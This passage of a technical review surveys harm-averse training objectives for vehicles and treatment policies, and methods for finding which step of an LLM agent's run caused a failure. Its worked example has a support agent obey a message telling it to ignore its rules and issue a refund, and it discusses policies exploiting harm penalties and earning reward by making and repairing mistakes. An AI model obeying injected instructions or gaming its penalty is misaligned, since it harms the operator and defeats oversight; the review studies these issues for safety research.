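U is the user's utility, h is the harm and κ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only if expected benefit rises by at least 1 + κ units. With κ = 0, it maximises expected utility as usual.

Penalising caused harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss.

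A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never makes the clever trade, although that trade always leaves Alice better off. If the assistant is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. It responds to market fluctuations whether or not its own actions caused them. The harm-averse assistant compares each outcome with leaving the investment alone. Each extra multiple of the investment adds $100 to the expected return and about $8.30 to the expected harm, so the assistant switches from multiplying by 20 to the clever trade when κ is about 12.

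Harm aversion can also make an agent too passive. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead and the default is not to brake. Braking reduces the collision probability by 0.4, but under the opposed-dangers rule it also causes a collision on 20% of these drives. The net value of braking is 0.4 − 0.2κ, so a vehicle with κ above 2 would stop braking for obstacles and collide twice as often. Under the shared-danger rule, braking causes none of these collisions, and the vehicle brakes whatever its κ. How the vehicle drives would therefore depend on an untestable assumption about noise.

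### When the environment changes

Richens and colleagues also argue that no substitute for counterfactual reasoning is reliable. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Factual objectives, such as ordinary rewards and costs, are those that depend only on the context, the action and the outcome. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise would make an agent that maximises it take a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default and that the user's preferences depend on outcomes, not just on the agent's action. Maximising the harm-penalised utility with any κ above 0 never leads to a strictly harmful action.

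The two treatments with 80% recovery show how this can happen. Suppose a designer knows that treatment 2 kills some patients and treatment 1 kills none, and therefore penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. The agent chooses treatment 1. Now suppose the mechanisms swap, so that treatment 1 is the poisonous one, while 80% of patients still recover with either. The agent's data look the same as before, so retraining doesn't change its choice, and it keeps giving what is now the more harmful treatment.

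But a harm-averse agent avoids this mistake only if someone gives it the new SCM. If it kept the old SCM and retrained on outcomes, it would make the same mistake, because the outcome statistics have not changed. The theorem also proves only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely. It is good evidence that a fixed reward cannot encode harm aversion in every environment, but weaker evidence that a harm-averse agent would do better in practice.

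The experiment applies the harm-averse objective to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A model fitted to randomised trials predicts the reduction in symptoms from the daily dose, and harm means that a patient does worse than they would have done on a zero dose. Maximising the average effect gives a dose of 19.3 mg a day, and setting harm aversion to 100 lowers it to 17.3 mg. Near the dose with the best average effect, small gains in benefit bring large increases in expected harm. Lowering the dose can halve the expected harm while giving up 0.2% of the average benefit, or cut the harm by 90% while giving up 2%.

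These figures come from the fitted model, not from patients who received the lower dose. They depend on the assumption that a patient's noise term is the same at every dose and is added to the effect. The utility covers only symptoms, so side effects do not count as harm.

In the same model, a factual objective that penalises variance can fail. It also leads to lower doses at first. Richens and colleagues then add noise that is large in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises. With this noise, the variance penalty favours doses that give less benefit and more harm than the dose with the best average effect.

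### A constraint on harm relative to a safe policy

The drug dose is a single decision, whereas a vehicle makes many and may cause a crash long before it happens. Vaskov and colleagues extend counterfactual harm to this setting and use it as a constraint. Their comparison is a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible, which the agent could switch to at any moment. They test an interventional constraint and a counterfactual one:

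- The interventional constraint compares averages. From each state the agent visits, its expected worst violation must not exceed the default policy's.
- The counterfactual constraint compares the two policies under the same noise and counts only the cases in which the agent does worse.

Suppose the default policy always overshoots a boundary by 1 metre, while the agent stops in time on dry roads and overshoots by 2 metres on wet ones. If half the roads are wet, both overshoot by 1 metre on average, so the agent satisfies the interventional constraint. Counterfactual harm includes the agent's extra overshoot on wet roads without subtracting its improvement on dry ones. It is therefore 1 metre on wet roads and 0 on dry ones, an average of 0.5 metres, so the agent violates the counterfactual constraint.

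Neither constraint requires the agent to be safer than necessary, so it may pass close to the boundary even if the default policy would have stayed well clear of it.

During training, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the agent's policy in the simulator and save the noise at each step.
2. From each visited state, simulate the default policy for four or five steps with the same noise.
3. Use a learned critic to estimate the default policy's violations after that.
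4. Compute the harm, clipped at zero, and keep the largest value over the episode.
5. Update the policy to increase reward and reduce harm, and adjust the penalty multiplier as usual.

Keeping the largest value matters because an agent may drive so fast that a crash becomes unavoidable. Braking at the moment of the crash would not have helped, so the harm there is small, but the constraint still counts the earlier state in which braking would have worked.

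Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained policy from 20,000 starting states. In one task, a rover had to drive round a U-shaped corridor with unknown friction. In the other, a tractor-trailer had to park among obstacles. The default policy could not avoid a violation from half of the rover's starting states and 22% of the tractor-trailer's. The table shows how often each trained policy did harm, meaning it did worse than the default policy, and how often it reached its goal safely when the default policy could have stayed safe.

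| Constraint during training | Rover: harm | Rover: success | Tractor-trailer: harm | Tractor-trailer: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with safe starting states only | 5% | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Interventional, on the size of violations | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Interventional, on their probability | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| Counterfactual, on the size of harm | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Counterfactual, on its probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

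A counterfactual constraint did best on both tasks. Limiting the probability of harm worked better for the rover, and limiting the size of harm worked better for the tractor-trailer. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the tractor-trailer could avoid harm entirely only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which a policy that samples its actions at random seldom does. Compared with the best interventional constraint, the best counterfactual one reduced harm by 1 percentage point for the rover and 3 for the tractor-trailer. The reported figures don't show how much results varied between training runs, so this is modest evidence that the counterfactual signal is better. On the tractor-trailer task, the constraint on the size of harm also led to the fewest and mildest violations overall. This is a fairer test than comparing harm, which the policy was trained to reduce.

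The extra simulation added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor-trailer. The increase was small because the simulator supplied both the equations and the exact noise, neither of which a vehicle learning from road data would have.

### Adjusting recorded outcomes

Doctors cannot replay a patient's illness with the same noise. Li and colleagues therefore work from a fixed set of records and assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under two treatments are correlated. Their method has two stages:

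1. For each state and action, estimate the mean and variance of the outcome. Use the copula formula to turn these into a harm rate relative to a reference action. Subtract β times the harm rate from each recorded outcome.
2. Train a policy on the adjusted outcomes with fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits the action-values to the outcome plus the best predicted value of the next state.

The number β sets how much of the total outcome the policy should give up to avoid harm. In an invented example with four patients and two decisions, choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

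The signal is counterfactual, but it is averaged over patients in the same state and does not use the individual's outcome. It relies on the records containing every common cause of treatment and outcome, and on the copula and its correlation ρ being correctly specified.

Li and colleagues prove a bound on the method's regret, which is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the chosen β. Leaving out constants, it has three terms:

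ε / (1 − γ)² + log(n) / ((1 − γ)³√n) + γᴷ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest error in the estimated harm rates, n is the number of recorded steps and K is the number of rounds of fitting. More data shrinks the second term, and more rounds shrink the third. Another bound limits how far the learned policy's harm can differ from the best policy's, and it is tighter when the best action is usually clearly better than the alternatives.

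The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With γ = 0.99, the second term has a factor of a million. More importantly, ε shrinks with more data only if ρ is correct. A wrong ρ could leave an error of more than 20 percentage points regardless of the number of patients. The bound also limits harm only relative to the best policy for the chosen β, which may itself cause a good deal of harm.

In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 steps, the method's policy caused the lowest average harm of the four tested, and its outcome was slightly below that of a policy trained to ignore harm. Li and colleagues did not compare it with an interventional penalty, which would be based on average effects. Such a penalty might have prevented much of the same harm, because in their linear simulation the action worsens the immediate outcome on average whenever the state variable is positive.

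They also applied the method to monthly records of HIV treatment for 8,916 synthetic patients over five years. The ranges cover correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.35 | 38% |
| Trained to ignore harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Harm penalty β = 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12–13% |
| Harm penalty β = 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8–11% |
| Harm penalty β = 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 7–8% |

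Li and colleagues describe this as reducing harm by about 70% with a comparable outcome. At the two higher penalties, harm falls by 58% to 76%, but the outcome is 13% to 19% lower.

The test of sensitivity to ρ is hard to interpret. The policy that ignores harm has a harm rate of 26.8% for all three correlations, although the formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ. Training seems to have used all three correlations, but scoring only one. The scoring also weights each recorded step only by the probability of that step's treatment, so it evaluates a new policy in the states that the historical treatment produced, not in those the new policy would lead to.

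Harm at each step covers only the immediate outcome, so it misses delayed accidents. Suppose a vehicle fails to brake at step 10 and crashes at step 30. Braking at step 10 would have made no immediate difference, and by step 30 it is too late to prevent the crash. The harm rate is therefore zero at both steps, and although the crash still lowers the ordinary outcome, the extra penalty for causing harm never applies. Vaskov and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing everything that follows from each state.

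### Responsibility among merging vehicles

When several vehicles learn together, a shared cost does not show which of them should change. *CARGO* addresses this for automated vehicles joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. A diffusion model, which generates examples by gradually removing random noise, produces eight possible futures for each of a vehicle's five actions. The tail risk of an action is the average cost of its two worst futures.

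The safe reference policy starts from the vehicle's current policy π and shifts probability towards actions with a lower tail risk R(a):

π_safe(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−b R(a))

A larger b gives a more cautious reference policy. A vehicle is responsible for the amount by which its action's tail risk exceeds the reference policy's average. The method computes this excess separately for each vehicle at risk, so that protecting one cannot cancel out endangering another. It gives more weight to vehicles that the agent seems to influence.

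To update the policy, the algorithm first looks for one with a higher reward. If the predicted safety costs are too high, it corrects that policy and requires a larger reduction in risk from the more responsible vehicles. If no correction passes the checks, it tries again without these requirements. If that also fails, it keeps the old policy.

The signal is interventional because the futures are generated from the current situation, without using later events to infer the noise. It assumes that the model of the other drivers is accurate and that there are no hidden common causes except those the model can infer from recent history.

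In dense traffic, all the vehicles on the slip road merged without a collision in 31.0% of *CARGO*'s test episodes, compared with 18.7% for the most successful competing method, a relative increase of 66%. Crashes occurred in 14 of 300 episodes (4.7%), compared with 32 (10.7%) for the competitor with the fewest crashes, a 56% reduction. Nearly two-thirds of *CARGO*'s episodes ended with neither a crash nor a complete merge, so the system was still far from reliable. In light traffic, the reported 14% reduction in crashes is the difference between 7 crashes and 6.

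Versions with parts removed show how much of this is due to attribution. These are the results in dense traffic:

| Version | Success | Crashes | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 m/s |
| Equal responsibility for every vehicle | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 m/s |
| No responsibility and no safety correction | 11.0% | 14.3% | 17.4 m/s |
| No reward for helping other vehicles | 2.3% | 19.3% | 20.5 m/s |

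The safety correction with equal responsibility lowers the crash rate by 7.7 percentage points. Assigning responsibility by excess risk lowers it by another 2.0, a difference of 6 crashes in 300 episodes that could be due to chance. Attribution has a much larger effect on success, because when every vehicle receives the same correction, they all slow down and many fail to merge. Its main benefit in dense traffic therefore seems to be less unnecessary caution. In light traffic it may also have improved safety, since the crash rate was 2.0% with attribution and 7.0% with equal responsibility.

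A separate experiment tested whether the system could tell influence from a hidden common cause. Three vehicles shared a hidden preference for certain actions, and vehicle B sometimes copied A while C sometimes copied B. When the vehicles copied 20% of the time, the system found both real links and almost never reported a false one. When they copied 10% of the time, it still found the real links in more than 90% of cases, but it reported a false link from A to C in 68% and from C to B in 57%. The system could therefore assign responsibility for the wrong vehicle's risk when influence is weak and the vehicles respond to the same conditions.

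### How a policy could exploit the penalty

Training searches for policies with low estimated harm, and the model will have underestimated the harm of some of them. Suppose ten candidate policies each cause harm on 5% of drives, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 1.9% on average, but the policy with that estimate still causes harm on 5% of drives.

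The HIV results are open to this problem, because the same estimated harm rates were used to train the policies and to score them. Scoring the policies with a separate model fitted to other patients would be a better check, although it could not detect a wrong ρ. For a method that learns in a simulator, the equivalent check is to count actual harm events in a different simulator or a controlled trial. *CARGO*'s crash rates measure such events, so they are a better test than its responsibility scores, but they come from the simulator in which it trained.

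Clipping harm at zero causes the opposite error. If an action is exactly as safe as the comparison, and the estimate of its harm has normally distributed errors with standard error s, the clipped estimate averages about 0.4s instead of zero. The agent is then penalised for uncertainty alone and may learn to avoid unfamiliar actions, including good ones. *CARGO* could be prone to this because it simulates only eight futures per action, though it reduces the error by using the same random noise for every action.

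An agent can exploit a lenient comparison even if every estimate is perfect. If the default policy only brakes, the agent can hit an obstacle as often as a braking vehicle would without penalty, even when steering onto the hard shoulder would have been safer. Some policies trained by Vaskov and colleagues stayed safe from starting states in which their default policy failed, so the default was not the safest option. They suggest adding evasive steering to the default, but found no sign that its weakness had made the agent less safe.

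Another weakness of *CARGO*'s reference is that it changes with the policy. With b = 1 and the collision probabilities as the risks, a vehicle that brakes for half of all obstacles is compared with a reference that brakes for 60%, and each failure to brake has an excess risk of 0.24. If the vehicle brakes for only 1%, the reference brakes for 1.5% and the excess falls to 0.006. A policy that habitually fails to brake would therefore be penalised very little for each failure. A larger b or a larger cost scale would weaken this effect, and *CARGO*'s separate limit on total cost provides some protection. A fixed reference policy would remove the incentive to lower the reference by braking less.

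None of these five studies compares interventional, counterfactual and actual-causation signals on the same task. Vaskov and colleagues compare the first two, while Herlau tests actual causation only against ordinary Q-learning. A useful comparison would need cases in which the signals disagree, such as the vehicle that brakes for an obstacle it would otherwise have hit and is struck from behind by a lorry. In that case, the interventional contrast favours braking and the counterfactual harm is zero, but braking is an actual cause of the collision. If agents trained on the three signals behaved differently in such cases, their collision rates would show which signal led to safer driving.

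## Replaying recorded runs to find the step that caused a failure

Many software agents consist of a language model that works through a task step by step and calls tools, such as a web search or a payment system. When one fails, an engineer may be able to restore the situation before any chosen step, change that step and run the agent again, which isn't possible with a vehicle that has crashed. The rerun shows what follows from the change, so the engineer doesn't have to predict it with a learned forward model, whose errors grow over a long rollout.

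### A run as a causal model

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run as a structural causal model (SCM) with four kinds of variable:

- The state sₖ is everything the language model receives at step k: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages so far.
- The action aₖ is a random draw from the policy, which is the language model itself.
- The tool result oₖ is what the environment returns.
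- The outcome score y, between 0 and 1, comes from a function that the engineer supplies. A fixed rule is safer here than a second language model acting as judge, because a judge adds its own errors.

Each action and tool result becomes part of the next state, so an early error can affect later steps. The engineer can intervene at step k in five ways: redraw the action from the same policy, force a particular action, replace the tool result, edit the message history, or switch to another model from that step on. The agent then makes all its later decisions again. Because those decisions are random, one rerun is weak evidence, so Shah repeats each intervention and reports a failure rate with a confidence interval.

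Restoring a state means feeding the recorded messages back to the model. A hosted model given the same messages may still not repeat its recorded action, because rounding errors vary with the number of requests the server processes together. Shah therefore measures how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. A model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, repeated its recorded actions exactly.

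### Redrawing one decision

In Shah's main example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing an instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. To test a step, the method keeps all the earlier actions, redraws that step from the unchanged policy and lets the agent continue. Suppose the agent gives in to such messages 30% of the time and always carries out a refund once it has decided on one:

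| Step redrawn | Failure rate in the reruns | Change from the recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 30% | −70 points |
| Decides to refund | 30% | −70 points |
| Calls the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The harmless lookup seems to matter as much as the decision to refund, because redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision after it. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In this example, that step is the decision to refund.

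The step identified as the point of commitment can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of not calling the refund tool when that step is rerun. With 20 reruns, about one would avoid the refund, and the interval would include zero. With 200, about ten would avoid it, the interval would exclude zero, and the point of commitment would move from the decision to the tool call.

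Comparing neighbouring steps is more robust. The failure rate after redrawing a step is the forecast of failure just before that step, the same quantity that Gelo and colleagues' network estimates from records. In the table, the forecast is 30% before the lookup, 30% before the decision and 100% before the tool call. The lookup didn't change the forecast, and the decision raised it by 70 points. If a tool result had come between the decision and the next step, the 70 points would also include its effect. The reruns have an advantage over the network because they start from the agent's full state, so no missing input can confound them.

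Redrawing misses habitual errors, as does any comparison with the agent's own usual behaviour. If the agent obeyed every such message, redrawing would not identify any step as the cause. Deleting the instruction from the message history, another of the five interventions, would reveal it.

### Failures that need two errors

Testing one step at a time also counts some effects twice. Shah built an SCM in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and his figures imply that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%. These effects of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to 161, but redrawing everything can lower the failure rate by only 91 points.

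Shapley values divide the 0.91 without double counting. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. The exact share is 0.455 for each of the two steps, and Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The estimate for a third, irrelevant step was nearly zero. In another three-step SCM, only the middle step mattered, and it was correctly identified as the point of commitment.

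These tests show that the estimators work on very small systems with known answers. The language-model runs are demonstrations with simulated tools, so they don't show how accurate the method would be on a run of 50 steps. Shapley values are also harder to use in real runs, because holding a late action fixed while redrawing an earlier one can produce nonsense, such as a refund for an order the agent never found.

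### Why a rerun is not a strict counterfactual

The method gives interventional answers, although Shah describes it as counterfactual. Each rerun keeps the recorded history up to the change and draws new noise for everything afterwards, so the reruns estimate how often the agent would fail from that point. A strict counterfactual would also keep the noise that affected the rest of the recorded run.

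Suppose the vehicle in the braking example collided after braking for an obstacle, and a perfect simulator could restart the drive just before it braked. In reruns where the vehicle does not brake, it avoids a collision 20% of the time. This figure would be the same if the recorded drive had ended safely, because the reruns do not use the recorded outcome. They therefore cannot narrow the range of 0 to 0.5 for the probability of necessity.

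For a language-model agent, the later noise includes the model's random sampling and the behaviour of outside services. If a search service was down during the recorded run but works during the reruns, the agent may succeed because the service is back, whichever step the engineer changed. Rerunning from the same point with the recorded action unchanged would reveal this, because those reruns would succeed too.

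Reusing the original random draws would bring the method closer to a strict counterfactual. In the refund example, redrawing the lookup would then usually leave the later decision unchanged, so the method would correctly attribute no effect to the lookup. Shah leaves this for later work because random draws are hard to match once two conversations diverge. A slightly different sentence at step 3 can change what every later draw means.

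### When one successful repair is enough

Instead of redrawing an action, an engineer can try to correct it. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a language model to propose K small corrections to each step of a failed run except the last. They apply each correction, work out what would follow and check the outcome. The step's causal responsibility score is:

CRS = 1 if at least one of the K corrections turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise

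Taking the best of several attempts can give a step a high score by luck. If each replacement independently has a 0.1 probability of succeeding by chance, a step given ten attempts has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of scoring 1. The main experiments used three attempts (K = 3), which lowers that chance to 27%. But in a run with eight candidate steps, the chance that at least one scores 1 is still 92%.

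A correction can also reliably prevent the failure when the original step was correct. Suppose an agent looks up an order correctly and later misreads the refund policy. Replacing the lookup with one that also adds a reminder of the policy would prevent the failure, so the lookup would get a score of 1. The score measures whether changing a step can repair the run, not whether the original step contributed to the failure.

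The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs repaired | Success per correction, with the answer shown | Success per correction, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 52.4% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| MBPP, short programs | 41.2% | 54.3% | 60.6% |
| SealQA Hard, web research | 21.9% | 62.6% | 41.4% |
| MedBrowseComp, medical research | 44.5% | 64.7% | 58.7% |

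The last two columns come from a separate test on smaller sets of runs. In the main experiments, the model proposing corrections saw the right answer but was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer made little difference on arithmetic and programming, but it cut the success rate on SealQA Hard by 21 percentage points, so some of those repairs seem to depend on the answer. Accuracy on MedBrowseComp rose from 30.8% to 61.6% after repair, but a user could not expect this gain because an agent in ordinary use has no answer key.

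Bonagiri and colleagues executed and tested every changed run only on the programming benchmark. On the other three, they relied on a language model to predict or grade the outcome. They checked 30 repairs by hand on each web benchmark and found that 91% and 86% of those they could score were correct.

They made several other checks, none of which rules out lucky repairs:

- Two further language models criticised the attributions on GSM8K, and 65% of the flagged steps survived. These critics read the transcript and do not rerun it.
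- Three repeats on the same 12 failed runs repaired seven, eight and six of them. The number of repairs was fairly stable, but the flagged steps may still have differed.
- A measure called CRS precision counts a flagged step as correct if some correction to it succeeds. That is almost the definition of the score, so a high value says little about causation.

One of the paper's tests suggests that the score can mark many steps in a run as responsible. On 100 failed GSM8K runs with five corrections per step, 615 of 825 steps had at least two successful corrections, or about six steps per run. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that only one to three steps are responsible in most failures. The other benchmarks had fewer than two such steps per run.

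A better control would redraw each step from the unchanged agent as many times as the model corrects it. If eight of ten corrections succeed and only one of ten redraws does, the difference of 0.7 is evidence that the correction matters. If seven of the ten redraws succeed, the original failure was probably bad luck. A large difference would show only that the correction helps, so the reminder added to the lookup would still pass this test.

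Repairing a failed program does not require finding the step that caused the failure. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80% of the failed programs, about twice as many as CausalFlow. CausalFlow's advantage is that its edits are smaller and show an engineer one place where a change would work.

### Finding the step by reading the transcript

Reading a recorded run to find the step that caused a failure takes much less compute than rerunning it. The usual test of this approach is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 126 failed runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 by a hand-designed team. Each run has a label for its decisive step, the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure. In the original study, the best language-model judge found that step in only about 14% of runs.

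Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, report much better results with a method called SOAP. It works on the internal activity of an open language model as that model reads the transcript:

1. Collect the model's internal representation of every step in a set of failed runs, without labels for the decisive steps.
2. Find the main directions in which these representations vary, and give a high error score to steps that have little component in a selected band of them.
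3. Use the model's attention, which indicates how much each step draws on earlier ones, to pass part of a later step's score back to the steps it depends on.

The last stage is necessary because the consequences of an error often look worse than the error. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying and failing to recover. Passing scores back raised accuracy on the automatically assembled teams from 39% to 48%.

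| Method | Language model | Automatic teams | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole transcript at once | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Judge reads step by step | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| ErrorProbe, an analyser with a verifier | Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| StepFinder, trained on labelled errors | Qwen3.5-9B | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Runs by the automatic teams average fewer than nine steps, so a random guess would be right about 12% of the time. Runs by the hand-designed team average 52 steps, so 34.5% is the more impressive result. But each test used only half the runs, so 34.5% is just ten correct answers out of 29. SOAP also needs some labelled runs, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used to choose its settings. They compared SOAP with judges based on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are no longer leading models, so a judge based on a newer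 model might do better.

The signal in these internal representations is hard to extract. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that the raw representations separate root-cause steps poorly from other steps, and trained an encoder to improve the separation. Before any scores are passed back, SOAP's accuracy on the automatic teams drops to 12% if it uses all the directions instead of the selected band.

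### Whether the labels are causal

A label in Who&When is a causal claim, since it identifies the error "responsible" for the failure. But annotators chose the labels by reading the runs, so neither a label nor a method's agreement with it shows that correcting the step would have prevented the failure. Agreement shows that the method can predict which step people blame. If a run contains two errors and either was enough to make it fail, annotators label the earlier one, but the run would still fail if only that error were corrected.

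People also have trouble agreeing on the exact step where reasoning goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a 2026 study of errors in written reasoning, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a piece of reasoning contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the first wrong step. Counting choices one step apart as agreement raised this to 64%. These figures come from 18 pieces of reasoning, and the annotators were looking for the first false statement, not the one most responsible for the answer.

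Labels that name the root cause of an agent's failure may be more reliable for choosing what kind of fix to try than for identifying the exact cause. For *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), an author rechecked such labels. Agreement on the exact cause was weak, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But in 81% of the cases that could be settled, the original label and the recheck implied the same kind of intervention.

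Even perfect labels would not always match a replay, because the two can correctly identify different steps. Suppose an agent selects the wrong product at step 1, and a message at step 3 reveals the mistake, but the agent carries on. The decisive step on Who&When is step 1, where the error began. The point of commitment may be step 3, the last step at which a different decision could still save the run.

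An engineer could test the Who&When labels directly by rerunning many of the recorded runs twice, once with the labelled step corrected and once with a randomly chosen step corrected, and comparing the success rates. If correcting the labelled step worked far more often, accuracy on Who&When would be much better evidence that a method finds the step that caused a failure.

### Turning responsibility into a training signal

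Diao and colleagues use judgements of responsibility to train tool-using agents with a method called ECHO. It can assign responsibility to both steps in the product example. Their version has five steps, in which a user asks for item A and wants to pay only by gift card:

| Step | What the agent does | ECHO's category | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B | New error | Penalty |
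| 2 | Checks the stock of item B before the mistake is visible | Inherited consequence | None |
| 3 | Continues with item B after the mistake is visible | Missed correction | Penalty |
| 4 | Switches to item A | Successful correction | Limited credit |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error | Separate penalty |

A separate language model, the judge, reads the whole run and proposes such events. It then reassesses up to eight actions using only the information available to the agent at the time, so that hindsight does not make a reasonable action look careless. ECHO uses a category of evidence only if human checks on at least 50 examples put the upper limit on that category's error rate at 10% or less.

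Steps 1 and 3 share the penalty for the wrong item equally. Step 4's credit is capped at half the penalty for the error it repairs. Without this cap, the agent could earn reward by making mistakes and fixing them. The cap does not guarantee fewer mistakes, though. Diao and colleagues construct a case in which training an agent to repair an error also makes the error more likely, because the same parameters control both actions.

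They trained two small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 92 customer-service tasks. ECHO had the highest score on five of six benchmarks at both sizes. Some of the leads were small, such as 40.6% against 40.2% on τ²-Bench for the larger model, and the competing models had different training. Comparisons between training signals for the same model are more informative:

| Training signal for the 8-billion-parameter model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-v3, multi-turn |
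|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| Final success or failure only | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Best simple rule for penalising errors | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| ECHO | 40.6% | 49.2% |

Among the simple rules, penalising the first error worked best on τ²-Bench, and penalising every error worked best on BFCL-v3. On τ²-Bench, the first-error rule by itself achieved about 70% of ECHO's gain over training on final outcomes. Removing the assessment made without hindsight hurt ECHO's performance most, and removing the cap on repair credit hurt it least.

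This is good evidence that judgements about individual steps help training, but weaker evidence that the judgements are causally correct, because ECHO never changes a step to see what follows. ECHO's judgements take less computation than reruns, but training involved 7,200 runs with up to nine requests to the judge for each, or up to about 65,000 requests in total.

### When a run cannot be repeated

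Testing every step by rerunning it takes far more computation. For a 50-step run with 20 reruns per step, the agent must complete 1,000 partial runs averaging about 25 steps each. That is about 25,000 steps, 500 times the original run, and a failure rate near 50% would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Estimating Shapley values takes even more computation. With 100 random orders of the steps and 10 reruns for each combination, the same run would need about 50,000 reruns.

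Short runs and few attempts keep the cost manageable. Bonagiri and colleagues spent about $85 on their main experiments. The total cost per successful repair was $0.05 for programming and $0.51 for SealQA Hard.

A quick reading of the transcript can also narrow the search. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes how ErrorProbe traces a visible failure back through the steps it depends on and then runs tools to check the candidate steps. Testing five candidates instead of 50 steps cuts the number of reruns by 90%, but the true cause may not be among the five.

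Some actions should never be repeated, such as sending an email or deleting a file, the examples Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) give in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. Rerunning the support agent a thousand times with a real payment system could issue hundreds of real refunds. If the harm event is the refund itself, the engineer can stop each rerun when the agent calls the refund tool and count the call as a failure. This does not work if the harm depends on what happens afterwards, such as how a customer responds to an email.

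Simulated tools avoid the side effects, and Shah's demonstrations use them. But the record contains replies only to the calls the agent originally made. If the agent makes a new search during a rerun, the simulated tool has to generate a result, so the rerun still depends on a model of the environment.

Restoring the environment can be harder than restoring the conversation. Liu and Li point out that reproducing hidden state and changing outside services requires snapshots and random seeds, which a text log does not contain. Suppose the agent's first attempt changed a customer's account. If the engineer restores the messages but not the account, the reruns start from a situation that never occurred. The snapshots have to be taken before the failure, so an engineer who wants to use replay must plan for it when building the system.

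Where reruns are impossible, Oh and colleagues suggest estimating an action's advantage from two versions of the same language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after:

A(s, a) = β log [π_after(a | s) / π_before(a | s)]

The constant β sets how strongly training kept the model close to its earlier version. An action gets a high score if training made it more likely. The score needs no reruns or step labels, and on Who&When it came close to the accuracy of a method trained specifically to find decisive steps. The formula is exact only if training reached the best possible policy for its reward. It measures the advantage for that reward, so it could miss a harm that the reward did not penalise.
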